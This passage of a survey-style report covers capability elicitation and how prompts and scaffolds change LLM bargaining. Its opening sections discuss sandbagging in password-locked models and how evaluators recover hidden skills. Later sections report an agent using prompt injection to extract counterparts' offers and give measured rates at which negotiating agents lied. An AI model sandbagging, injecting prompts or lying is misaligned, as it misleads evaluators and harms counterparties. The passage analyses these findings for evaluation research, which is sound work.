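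Changing activations at first looked like a poor substitute for training. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) found that fine-tuning recovered hidden skills and that adding a fixed push to the activations failed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) revisits this result with eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Instead of adding a fixed amount, the researchers set the activations along the chosen direction to the value that they had in an honest run. This recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning. (A figure above 100% means that the model did slightly better than in its honest condition.)

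The lock kept accuracy low until the value came close to that of an honest run, so a push that was slightly too weak had no effect. The direction also depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance. A soft seller's habit of conceding may change more gradually, so that a partial push would have a partial effect, but these experiments don't test that.

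The most widely used approach is to fine-tune the model on a small number of correct demonstrations, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Methods that change activations need access to the model's internals, and anyone with that access can already fine-tune, as *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges.

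These results are good evidence that a little training can recover a skill that researchers hid on purpose, since one worked solution can hardly teach a model mathematics. They are weaker evidence about skills that nobody hid on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a naturally hidden skill may be less prominent inside the model than one that researchers had just trained into it. Taylor and colleagues also used tests with clear correct answers, which a negotiation lacks.

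### When a low score can count as a limit

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets out what testers have to show before they treat a measured score as an upper limit, and divides the problem into two parts.

Some people might get more out of a model than its testers did. Redwood addresses this by comparing the two groups' skill and effort. If the testers studying fraud are more skilled than the likely fraudsters, have more time and know the same techniques, their best result is a reasonable limit for now on what fraudsters could get from the model. It stops being a reasonable limit when the techniques improve, so Redwood recommends repeating the tests, which helps only if the developer still controls the model.

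The other part concerns the model itself, which might do better in real use than in the test because something in the real situation brings out different behaviour. Fine-tuning can rule this out if three claims hold:

- A model that underperforms in the test also underperforms on the training tasks.
- Underperforming on those tasks costs it reward.
- Training then actually removes the underperformance.

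A seller that concedes early to everyone easily satisfies the first claim, because the habit will show up in almost any practice sale. A model that underperformed only in a few important tests would be much harder to catch.

The second claim gets weaker as models improve. Training discourages a bad move only if the demonstrator knows a better move or the grader can recognise a better one. Models may also do best with methods that no person would demonstrate. Redwood mentions research engineering tasks in which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. In a negotiation, a model might do best by sending twenty different package offers at once, which it wouldn't learn by imitating people. It could learn such a method through reinforcement learning, but only if it tries the method at some point.

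According to Redwood, a successful experiment with password-locked models shows only that a method can recover performance researchers have already seen. If the model could do better under conditions nobody has found, even its score with the password understates its ability.

*Black-box* tests, which use only a model's outputs, can't show that a model lacks a skill, because someone may always find a better prompt. Even for a single prompt, repeated failures don't rule out success. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

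In *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, an online exchange about this problem, one participant concedes that tests can't provide strict guarantees but hopes for probabilistic forecasts, such as a range that a model's ability will fall within 95% of the time. This goal is more realistic, and it is enough for many decisions. But such forecasts are reliable only if future elicitation methods bring gains like those of past ones, and a range based on Astra's Standard scores might easily have excluded 99.9%.

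### Guidance for testers

METR's guidelines date from March 2024, and its *Autonomy evals guide* still labels the collection version 0.1. METR tells testers to improve the model's performance on one set of tasks and then measure it on another. Testers should sort the remaining failures into three groups, which METR illustrates with computer tasks but which also fit bargaining.

A *spurious* failure, such as a seller stopping to wait for its owner's approval, has an easy fix that works almost everywhere, and testers may correct it even during the final test. A *real* failure, such as misjudging what the buyer's offers imply, has no obvious fix, so testers should work on it beforehand and then count any errors that remain. In a *tradeoff*, a simple fix helps in some cases and causes problems in others.

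Tradeoff is a better label than spurious for conceding early, because the right amount of firmness varies from buyer to buyer, as the earlier example showed. The habit can look spurious at first because METR's signs of a spurious habit include that an attentive person without special expertise can spot it and that the errors mostly go in one direction. The label affects the score, because a tester who corrects each early concession during the final test is doing part of the bargaining. METR accepts that wrong labels can raise or lower a score. It calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not run a full evaluation this way when it wrote them.

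METR also asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong.

UK AISI's protocol is a checklist for experiments. The institute asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test answers out of the material they use for elicitation, and report methods that failed as well as those that worked. It also considers who might use a model, since a lone amateur can't run the elaborate setups that a well-funded group can. It says that norms for the more intuitive parts of elicitation, such as writing good prompts, are still developing.

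The UK also belongs to an international network of government testing bodies, which issued joint guidance in July 2026. Testers often standardise both prompts and scoring. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends always scoring every model the same way, but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Testers are asked to record every change they make and how it affected the result. The guidance also warns that elicitation can *overfit*, meaning that it works only on the cases used to develop it. It leaves out tests of propensity and most of the problems specific to AI agents, so it covers a multiple-choice test of empathy better than a long negotiation.

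For the seller, the advice about separate tasks means choosing an instruction with one group of buyers and measuring its effect with another. Suppose a tester tries twenty instructions on the first group, and the best one averages $62. Some of that is usually luck, because the tester picked the highest of twenty noisy results. If the same instruction averages $57 with the second group, the tester should report $57.

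## How much do instructions and scaffolds change the way models bargain?

Three large studies seem to give different answers. In a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), all the agents used the same model, so only their instructions could explain why some did better than others. In PieArena, the source of the job-offer scores in earlier sections, a scaffold made some models much better negotiators but barely changed others. In Anthropic's Project Deal, telling Claude to bargain hard had no measurable effect on prices.

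### One model, hundreds of prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MIT competition, in which 278 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. MIT Sloan (2026), the university's business school, announced the study's publication in the journal *PNAS* in June 2026. Entrants came from more than 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan, and about three in ten had considerable or extensive negotiating experience.

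Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at a low temperature of 0.2. The researchers chose this model because it was cheap and, in pilot tests, followed prompts more faithfully than other OpenAI models. They added the same text to every entry, including a reminder that the agent could walk away.

In the first round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the second, 197 agents haggled over a chair and negotiated a lease and a job offer, both with several terms. Entrants could practise on a lamp sale and a lease, but did not see the chair sale or the job offer in advance. Every agent met every other agent, apparently once in each role, which gives 254 × 253 + 3 × 197 × 196 = 180,098 negotiations. Early reports of about 120,000 negotiations evidently covered only the second round.

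When a tester picks the best of many prompts, its high score is usually partly due to luck. Vaccaro and colleagues checked for this by resampling results from the first round, and found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to produce the same winner at least 95% of the time.

The scores covered the value each agent claimed, the total value it created, the number of messages it needed and the impression it left. The counterpart rated that impression by filling in a questionnaire, designed for human negotiators, about the fairness of the deal, the relationship, the outcome and the process. People also negotiated with some of the agents, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with the ratings agents gave.

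### Friendly prompts and forceful ones

GPT-4.5 rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth, on a scale from 0 to 100, and one of the researchers rated some of the prompts as a check. Warmth here means being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. The researchers also scored prompts for dominance, or assertiveness, and fitted an equation of this form to each outcome:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

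The number β₁ estimates how the outcome changes with warmth among agents that are equally dominant, and β₂ does the same for dominance.

Across all negotiations with several terms, including those that ended without a deal, warmer agents earned more points and created more value. Among completed deals alone, warmer agents earned fewer points, and warmth had no significant effect on value creation. More dominant agents claimed more value in completed deals.

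Warm agents scored higher overall because they reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points and got 500 if the talks failed. In an invented example, a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and averages 1,800 points in those deals, while a cold one closes 60% and averages 2,200. Counting failures, the warm agent averages 1,670 points and the cold one 1,520, so the warm agent does better overall despite earning less per completed deal.

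All the agents used the same model, so differences between them came from their prompts. It is less clear that warmth itself caused those differences. Someone who writes a friendly prompt may also tell the agent to find terms that suit both sides, which would lower the price at which it settles. To isolate tone, the researchers would have had to vary only the friendliness of a single prompt.

### The agent that prepared

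Inject+Voss, one of the best agents at claiming value, used *prompt injection* (writing text that gets another model to act against its own instructions) to get its counterparts to reveal what they might offer. When one then proposed something worse, the agent asked "How am I supposed to do that?", a question the negotiation trainer Chris Voss recommends. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which ruined its overall result.

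The winning prompt made its agent reason through five steps before bargaining:

- Clarify its role, its goals and which goals matter most.
- Put a value on each item or feature under discussion.
- Set an acceptable price range and a walk-away point, and find market facts to support them.
- Consider what the counterpart might want and what each side knows that the other doesn't.
- Compare several strategies in a table and choose one.

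The prompt also told the agent to keep this reasoning from its counterparts. The agent earned more points than any other agent in the negotiations with several terms and ranked in the 99th percentile for value creation. Its counterparts also gave it the second-highest ratings in the competition.

This is fair elicitation by the standard Greenblatt and colleagues set for prompts, because the prompt named the questions and GPT-4o mini had to find the answers. The model normally replies without reasoning first, so the prompt's steps made it do reasoning it would otherwise have skipped. The same prompt would presumably help many newer models less, because they reason before every reply.

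The competition compared prompts with one another, so it measures how much one model's results can vary with its instructions. It doesn't measure an elicitation gap, which would require a plain instruction as the baseline. The winning prompt combined all five steps with secrecy, so its success doesn't show which part mattered.

### Notes and plans in PieArena

PieArena does have that starting point, because Zhu and colleagues tested 13 models with the case materials alone and then with a two-module scaffold. The state-tracking module has the model take the counterpart's perspective and infer its preferences. The planning module then sets a goal and tactics for the next round. In a job negotiation, the first module might record that the recruiter keeps coming back to the start date, and the second might plan to offer an earlier start in return for a higher salary. Zhu and colleagues also examined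 each module's contribution separately, but the results below are for both together.

The table extends the earlier job-offer results to all 13 models, with 20 mirror-play negotiations in each condition. It shows the share of the possible surplus that each model reached, first by default and then with the scaffold. The trained students averaged 0.874.

| Model | Surplus in verified deals | Significant gain? | Verified deals out of 20 | Surplus over all 20 runs |
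|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 0.854 → 0.962 | Yes | 19 → 15 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 → 0.860 | Yes | 20 → 12 | 0.75 → 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 → 0.903 | Yes | 19 → 20 | 0.76 → 0.90 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 → 0.934 | Yes | 18 → 18 | 0.76 → 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 → 0.895 | Yes | 18 → 16 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.780 → 0.860 | No | 19 → 20 | 0.74 → 0.86 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 → 0.891 | Yes | 16 → 16 | 0.65 → 0.71 |
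| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.822 → 0.860 | No | 19 → 17 | 0.78 → 0.73 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.902 → 0.938 | No | 16 → 15 | 0.72 → 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 → 0.941 | No | 19 → 18 | 0.88 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 → 0.970 | No | 19 → 19 | 0.91 → 0.92 |
| Grok 4 | 0.943 → 0.941 | No | 18 → 18 | 0.85 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 → 0.948 | No | 20 → 18 | 0.95 → 0.85 |

By default, six models did significantly worse than the students and three did significantly better. With the scaffold, no model did significantly worse and five did significantly better. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the scaffold mainly helps weaker models catch up.

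Those comparisons use only *verified* deals, in which both copies produced a valid record and the two records matched. The last column multiplies the surplus in verified deals by the fraction of runs that produced one, so runs without a verified deal count as zero. On this measure, the 13 models average 0.79 by default and 0.78 with the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 still gains from the scaffold, and by more than when only verified deals are counted. Grok 3 gets worse, and Gemini 2.5 Flash loses almost a third of its score because only 12 of its 20 runs ended in a verified deal.

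A difference of one or two deals in 20 could easily be chance, but the drop from 20 to 12 probably isn't. In some of the missing deals, the two copies may have agreed but one of them wrote an unusable record. The scaffold clearly helped several models write better contracts when they completed them, but the evidence that it made them more useful negotiators overall is much weaker.

### Bad paperwork and bad sums

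When different models negotiated with each other, only 68.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's default outputs met the required format, while most models were close to 100%. Claude's rate rose to 74.5% with the scaffold. Claude usually failed by adding a comment or explanation to an otherwise correct final answer. Its outputs were valid in 94.1% of price-only cases, compared with 55.4% of cases with several terms. METR would call this a spurious failure, because a line of code that removes the extra text would fix much of it.

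The scaffold also made some models worse at arithmetic. In cases with several terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in calculating payoffs fell from 80.0% to 56.8%, and Grok 3 Mini's fell from 80.6% to 62.5%. GPT-5.2 stayed at 100%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the notes and plans overloaded the weaker models, which already had long instructions, scoring rules and a transcript to read.

Models that calculated poorly did not necessarily negotiate bad deals. Grok 3 calculated correctly only 15.3% of the time by default but still had the largest gain in the table. A model may be able to tell which term matters more to each side without calculating the exact total.

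The scaffold also changed how often agents lied. Claude Opus 4.5's lie rate fell from 26.8% to 19.1% with the scaffold, while GPT-4.1's rose from 32.9% to 45.7%. These rates come from another language model's judgements, which Zhu and colleagues checked against those of people and other models. A firm that installs a scaffold to get better deals may also make its agent more or less honest with suppliers.

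### Ranking models by what they claim

To rank how well models claim value, Zhu and colleagues ran cross-play in three cases and estimated a skill θ for each model. For a match between models *i* and *j* in case *s*, the expected share for model *i* is

μ = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ + γ*x* + φₛ)

Here σ is the same function as in the earlier ability formula, *x* is +1 if model *i* speaks first and −1 if it speaks second, and γ is the effect of speaking first. The term φₛ is the advantage of the role that model *i* plays in that case. The actual share varies around μ, by an amount that can differ from case to case, and follows a *beta distribution*, which describes fractions between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the values that made all the observed shares most probable.

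In the price-haggling case, GPT-5's default skill was 0.460 and Claude Opus 4.5's was −0.318. The difference is 0.778, so GPT-5 should get about 69% of the surplus if neither role nor speaking order gives an advantage. But role mattered a lot (φ = 0.477), so GPT-5 should get about 78% in the favoured role and 57% in the other. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage.

Earlier rankings often recorded only who won, so a 51% share and a 95% share counted as the same result. Zhu and colleagues' model predicted the shares in matches set aside for testing with about 14% lower squared error than the best alternative based on wins and losses.

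Scaffolds changed some models' rankings. Without them, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first in the cases with several terms and eleventh of 13 in price haggling. It got a large share of a job deal, even though two copies of it bargaining with each other left a fifth of the possible surplus unclaimed. With scaffolds on both sides, it fell to fourth in the cases with several terms and stayed eleventh in haggling. GPT-5 stayed first overall, while GPT-5.2 fell from third to ninth. Many of these models are too close for their exact ranks to mean much, but a firm that plans to use a scaffold shouldn't choose its model from a ranking made without one.

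These rankings can't show how much the scaffold improved any model, because every model in that condition had it. If all 13 models improved equally at claiming value, their shares would stay the same.

### GPT-5 against trained students

In the property sale with students, GPT-5 took an average of 60% of the surplus across a balanced sample of 68 sessions. It beat the students both by default and with the scaffold, and the difference between the two conditions was not significant.

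The students always played the seller, so we can't separate GPT-5's skill from any advantage in being the buyer. In the other price-haggling case, role alone would have given one of two equally skilled models about 62%. The property case may be more even, but showing that GPT-5 was the better bargainer would require a test with the roles reversed.

The second exercise was a job negotiation that students did as their final assignment, just after a lesson on trading one term for another. GPT-5 always had the scaffold, and the roles were balanced. Students got 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 got 46.2%, but the difference was not significant in a sample of 40. Students did better here than in the property sale, though the lesson may not be the reason, because the case, the setting and the time available also changed.

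### Selling the office's old belongings

For Project Deal in December 2025, Anthropic gave each of the 69 employees $100 to spend. After the interviews, the Claude agents posted listings and bargained on the company's Slack with no further human input. In the market whose trades the employees actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Three other markets ran in parallel. Two of the four used only Claude Opus 4.5. The other two assigned people to Opus or Haiku at random, so any consistent difference between the two groups' results should come from the models.

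Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the same items across 782 deals in the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are roughly 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. They may slightly overstate Opus's bargaining skill, because some of its advantage could have come from finding better trading partners.

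*LLM Rationalis?* found that bargaining did not improve with better models, which tended to make offers near the edge of the possible range regardless of their bargaining power.

Employees in Project Deal gave their own bargaining instructions in interviews, rather than being randomly assigned them. Claude read the interviews and classified which employees had asked for aggressive bargaining, such as one who wrote "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Their asking prices were about $26 higher than other people's. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the $6 advantage of aggressive sellers shrank to $0.95. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

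Whether to adjust for the asking price depends on the question. An analysis of whether the word "aggressive" makes an agent haggle better should adjust for the price, because the employee chose it. But a high opening price is also one of a hard bargainer's main tools, and an analysis that removes its effect can't show whether asking for more leads to a higher sale price.

The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect from instructions. The estimate for buyers had a p-value of 0.778, which implies a 95% confidence interval from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus. For sellers, the range is from a loss of about $0.80 to a gain of about $2.70, and that upper limit is nearly the same as the benefit of having Opus as the seller. Anthropic's data are therefore compatible with instructions mattering about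 as much as the choice of model, as well as with its claim that the model mattered much more.

### Seven personalities

Aggressive instructions had large effects in an experiment on older models. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, seven personas and had them play 1,737 rounds of a price game. The seller's cost was 40 units and the buyer would pay up to 60.

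Changing the persona moved prices about as much as changing the model did. Average selling prices ranged from 43.6 to 56.0 across personas and from 40.1 to 55.1 across models. Competitive sellers got 56.0 on average, sellers with no persona got 47.5 and cooperative sellers got 43.9. Competitive buyers paid 46.4, and cooperative buyers paid 52.4.

Some of this comes from the opponents, which also had personas. A competitive seller often faced a buyer that the researchers had told to be altruistic or cooperative. The averages also count draws, including failed negotiations, as 50, the midpoint. A seller that pushed until the talks collapsed was therefore not penalized, although only 5.5% of rounds were draws.

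### Why the results differ

In PieArena, weaker negotiators gained more, in large part because they had more room to improve. The eight models that started below 0.86 gained between 0.038 and 0.107 in their verified deals, while none of the other five gained more than 0.035. GPT-5 started so close to the maximum that it could have gained only 0.040.

The strongest models also closed less of the distance between their starting score and the maximum. Claude Opus 4.5 closed about half of it, GPT-5 closed about a quarter, and Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro closed none. They may already have been doing what the scaffold asks for. The MIT competition fits this pattern too, since GPT-4o mini was the weakest of the 13 models in TERMS-Bench. But a low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost as much room to improve as Opus and closed only about a fifth of the distance.

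A lack of room to improve can't explain the result in Project Deal. Its main model, Claude Opus 4.5, made one of the largest gains in PieArena and ranked near the bottom at haggling over a price, so it had more room to improve than most frontier models of the time.

A better explanation is that an instruction to be aggressive changes the agent's style more than its strategy. One employee, Rowan, asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and Claude fully adopted the persona. The agent was trying to buy a folding bicycle listed at about $75. It offered $55 and agreed to $65, the midpoint, which an agent without the persona could have reached by splitting the difference. By contrast, the MIT winner's prompt and the PieArena scaffold affect what the agent works out before it makes an offer.

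The persona results are the main evidence against this explanation, because changing the persona changed prices. But the competitive buyer's prompt included instructions to push aggressively and spend as little as possible, which clarified the goal as well as setting a tone. Project Deal's category also mixed style with strategy, since "lowball at first" is a tactic. The distinction between the two is useful, but neither study separated them cleanly.

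The studies also measured different things. The gains in the PieArena table are in total surplus, which depends on finding good trades between terms. Most Project Deal sales had only a price to settle, so there would have been few such trades for a scaffold to help find. In PieArena's own price-only cases, the scaffold made no significant difference to GPT-5 against students and left Claude Opus 4.5 in eleventh place. The same model could therefore show a large gain in job offers and no detectable gain in used goods.

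Markets also differ in how far a tough negotiator can move the price. In the persona game, each side had one possible partner and 20 units to divide. A seller on Slack could turn to another buyer, so a buyer who made a lowball offer might lose the item. In one Project Deal market, several interested buyers pushed the price of a lab-grown ruby above Opus's $60 asking price. The effect of a stronger model varies between markets too. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated retail sales in which buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more.

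Hard bargaining can still be profitable when traders compete. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several frontier models and specially built statistical agents in a multiplayer trading game. The statistical agents earned the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive offers. The language models traded more conservatively. The statistical agents calculated how aggressive to be, using estimates they updated as they played. An employee who types "negotiate hard" leaves that calculation to Claude.

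Sample size may also explain some of the disagreement. The MIT researchers had 180,098 negotiations, enough to detect a small effect of tone. Anthropic had 782 deals and 69 people, each of whom gave the same instructions in every market.

Project Deal's parallel markets would be a good way to measure how much instructions and scaffolds change bargaining. Each person's agent could get a plain instruction in one market, an aggressive one in another, and the MIT winner's five preparation steps in a third, with the same items and asking prices in all three.

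## Does a model use what it understands about the other side?

PieArena's planning scaffold has a model write down what its counterpart wants before it plans an offer. This helps only if the model uses the note well. For example, a seller who learns that a buyer needs a car by Friday can charge extra for quick delivery or include it for free. Testers can use directed probing to check the model's understanding separately from the deal it gets.

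### Asking, reading and measuring

The simplest way to test what a model understands about the other side is to ask it. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) divided negotiation into 35 small tasks, using four collections of conversations between people. In one collection, two campers divide food, water and firewood. The tasks included naming the tactic in a message, inferring which item the partner cared about most, and writing the next reply.

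GPT-4 was the best of six models at inferring the partner's priorities. The small open models mostly did no better than always giving the most common answer. On 50 examples, experts also rated how strategic the replies were from 1 to 5. In the camping negotiation, GPT-4 averaged 3.24 and people averaged 3.38, not a significant difference. In a simpler game about dividing balls, hats and books, GPT-4 averaged 4.04, significantly below the human average of 4.39.

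So GPT-4 could understand a partner fairly well and write a decent next message. But rating one message can't show whether a model would follow a plan through a whole negotiation, and asking a direct question, as with the false-belief stories, can't show what the model would consider without being asked.

A tester can instead read the reasoning that many models write before they reply, which can show a model considering the other side unprompted. This reasoning may still be a poor guide to what produced the reply, because a model can write down considerations that don't affect its reply and leave out others that do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that written reasoning can be flawed or unfaithful.

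The third method looks for the information inside the model. Researchers record a model's activations on many stories and label each story, for example with 1 if a character believes a statement and 0 if not. They then train a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to predict the label:

*P*(label is 1) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the same function as in the ability formula. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the rest of the model may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

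### A car with ten terms

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) combined the second method with full negotiations. The Salesforce researchers had two copies of a model negotiate ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Each agent's score for a deal was a weighted sum of these terms, with new random weights in every negotiation. The researchers rescaled the score so that 0 was the agent's walk-away value and 1 was the value of its ideal deal.

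The researchers varied who received a ranked list of the other side's preferences, and ran 100 negotiations per condition. They used Qwen3-235B for the main experiments and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1, both open models from 2025.

| Who had the other side's list | Qwen buyer | Qwen seller | Qwen no deal | DeepSeek buyer | DeepSeek seller | DeepSeek no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
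| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained about 0.07 with either model, while the seller lost 0.044 with Qwen and 0.016 with DeepSeek. The buyers' gains probably aren't due to chance. The sellers' losses could be, because the reported standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.10 to +0.01 for the Qwen seller and −0.09 to +0.06 for the DeepSeek seller. Even at the top of its interval, the Qwen seller gained almost nothing from knowing what the buyer wanted.

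These averages appear to cover only completed deals, because the standard errors are too small for samples that include many zeros. If failures are counted as zero, the Qwen seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's hardly changes, from 0.57 to 0.56. The failure rates are noisy. In the condition without lists, 13% of Qwen's negotiations failed, but only 5% failed when Cosentino and colleagues ran it again for another experiment.

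The agents had noticed the list. A language model extracted each claim about what the other side wanted from their private reasoning. A claim counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most heavily weighted preferences and got the direction right. Informed buyers' accuracy was above 70% by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers improved more slowly. Before any offer, one informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual service, which were the seller's top three preferences.

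Much of this accuracy comes from reading the list in the prompt. Agents without a list also scored above chance, which is stronger evidence that the models can infer preferences from a conversation.

When the two sides preferred different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave up their preferred car model or interior got little or nothing extra for the car in return, as the average price differed by less than $1,000.

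In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price also depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. If the two sides had traded well, the side that cared more about price would have done better on it and given up something else in return. As in the NegotiationArena re-run, though, the researchers didn't assign the opening prices, so the pattern doesn't prove that the opening price caused the final price.

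### One turn by hand

To see where the value went, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two numbers each time an agent revised its offer:

- concession toward the counterpart: *c* = Σ max(0, *d*ᵢ · Δᵢ)
- own gain: *g* = (1/*K*) Σ sign(θₖ) · Δₖ

The first sum covers the terms for which the agent's reasoning mentions the counterpart's preference. For each one, *d*ᵢ is +1 if the agent believes the counterpart wants more of it and −1 if less, and Δᵢ is the change in the offer. The second sum covers the agent's own *K* most important terms, and sign(θₖ) is +1 if the agent wants more of the term and −1 if less.

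In an invented example of one turn, the seller's top three terms are price, trade-in allowance and down payment. The seller notes in its reasoning that the buyer wants a lower price, so it cuts the price from $43,000 to $40,000 and leaves the other terms unchanged. A seller's price can range from $25,000 to $55,000, so the $3,000 cut is a change of −3/30 = −0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

- *c* = (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.1
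- *g* = (−0.1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = −0.033

The seller has given something up and asked for nothing in return. If it also raises the down payment from 20% to 25%, that is a change of 5/25 = +0.2, because down payments range from 15% to 40% for sellers. The concession is still 0.1, but its own gain becomes (−0.1 + 0 + 0.2) / 3 = +0.033, which is the pattern of a trade.

In the experiments, a negotiator's own gain was usually near zero or negative on turns when it made a concession. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Qwen and DeepSeek sellers both moved toward what they thought the buyer wanted. DeepSeek buyers also moved toward what they thought the seller wanted, but Qwen buyers moved away from it.

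Own gain is a crude measure. It counts all of the top terms equally, so if the seller's weights were 0.6 for price and 0.1 for down payment, the second offer would still leave it 0.04 worse off. It also covers only one turn, so a seller that cuts its price and receives annual service in the buyer's next message appears to get nothing in return. The final scores don't have this problem and are the stronger evidence that informed sellers bargained badly.

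### A plan before every offer

Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to fill in a short plan before each offer, naming something to concede, something to demand in return, and the resulting package. This should have helped if the models could identify what to trade but weren't asking for it.

It made no clear difference to efficiency. The measure is how far a deal falls from the nearest Pareto-optimal one, so lower is better.

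| | Qwen, no plan | Qwen, plan | DeepSeek, no plan | DeepSeek, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side informed | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.120 |
| Both sides informed | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.074 | 0.066 |

In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. Following its plan, the seller offered free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each message proposed a sensible trade, but the two trades would move the allowance in opposite directions.

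The table also shows that giving both sides the lists brought deals much closer to Pareto-optimal. With Qwen, the improvement is more than three times its standard error. The models did use what they knew about each other, at least well enough to avoid some wasteful deals, but they didn't reliably use it to claim more for themselves. The plan experiment provides little evidence about claiming, because both sides had the plan.

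### Mouldy crisps

A similar gap appears in much simpler tasks. SimpleToM contains 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Gu and colleagues ask whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, after telling the model that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two answers, so guessing scores 50%.

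| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15% is much worse than guessing. GPT-4o consistently judged people as though they knew what the reader knows. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest of the 21 models tested, so these results don't cover the most capable models of late 2026. *DialToM* (2026) mentions a second benchmark, RecToM, on which there was also a gap between inferring mental states and predicting behaviour.

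Gu and colleagues tried several kinds of help on three of the models. In the *reminder* condition, they put the model's own answer about what Mary knows into the prompt. They also tried a general instruction to think step by step, and a specific one to think step by step and consider what each person is aware of. The table shows accuracy on behaviour, then on judgement.

| Help | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
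|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% / 15.3% | 58.2% / 10.0% | 67.0% / 24.9% |
| General instruction | 62.8% / 39.2% | 57.2% / 35.2% | 77.2% / 39.4% |
| Reminder | 82.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 25.8% | 96.9% / 84.1% |
| Specific instruction | 87.4% / 86.7% | 87.5% / 79.9% | 92.7% / 77.8% |
| Reminder and specific instruction | 93.5% / 94.7% | 94.9% / 90.7% | 96.9% / 96.5% |

The reminder added no facts that the model couldn't produce itself, so the large gains are good evidence that it could already make these predictions. Without the reminder, it often failed to notice that Mary's knowledge mattered. In another story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o had to predict what her neighbour would do. Told to think step by step, it reasoned that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, without considering that the neighbour couldn't see it.

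Gu and colleagues interpret the need for such specific help as a sign of fragility. That is fair if the skill includes noticing what is relevant, as it does in a negotiation, where nobody reminds the model.

### When help is not enough

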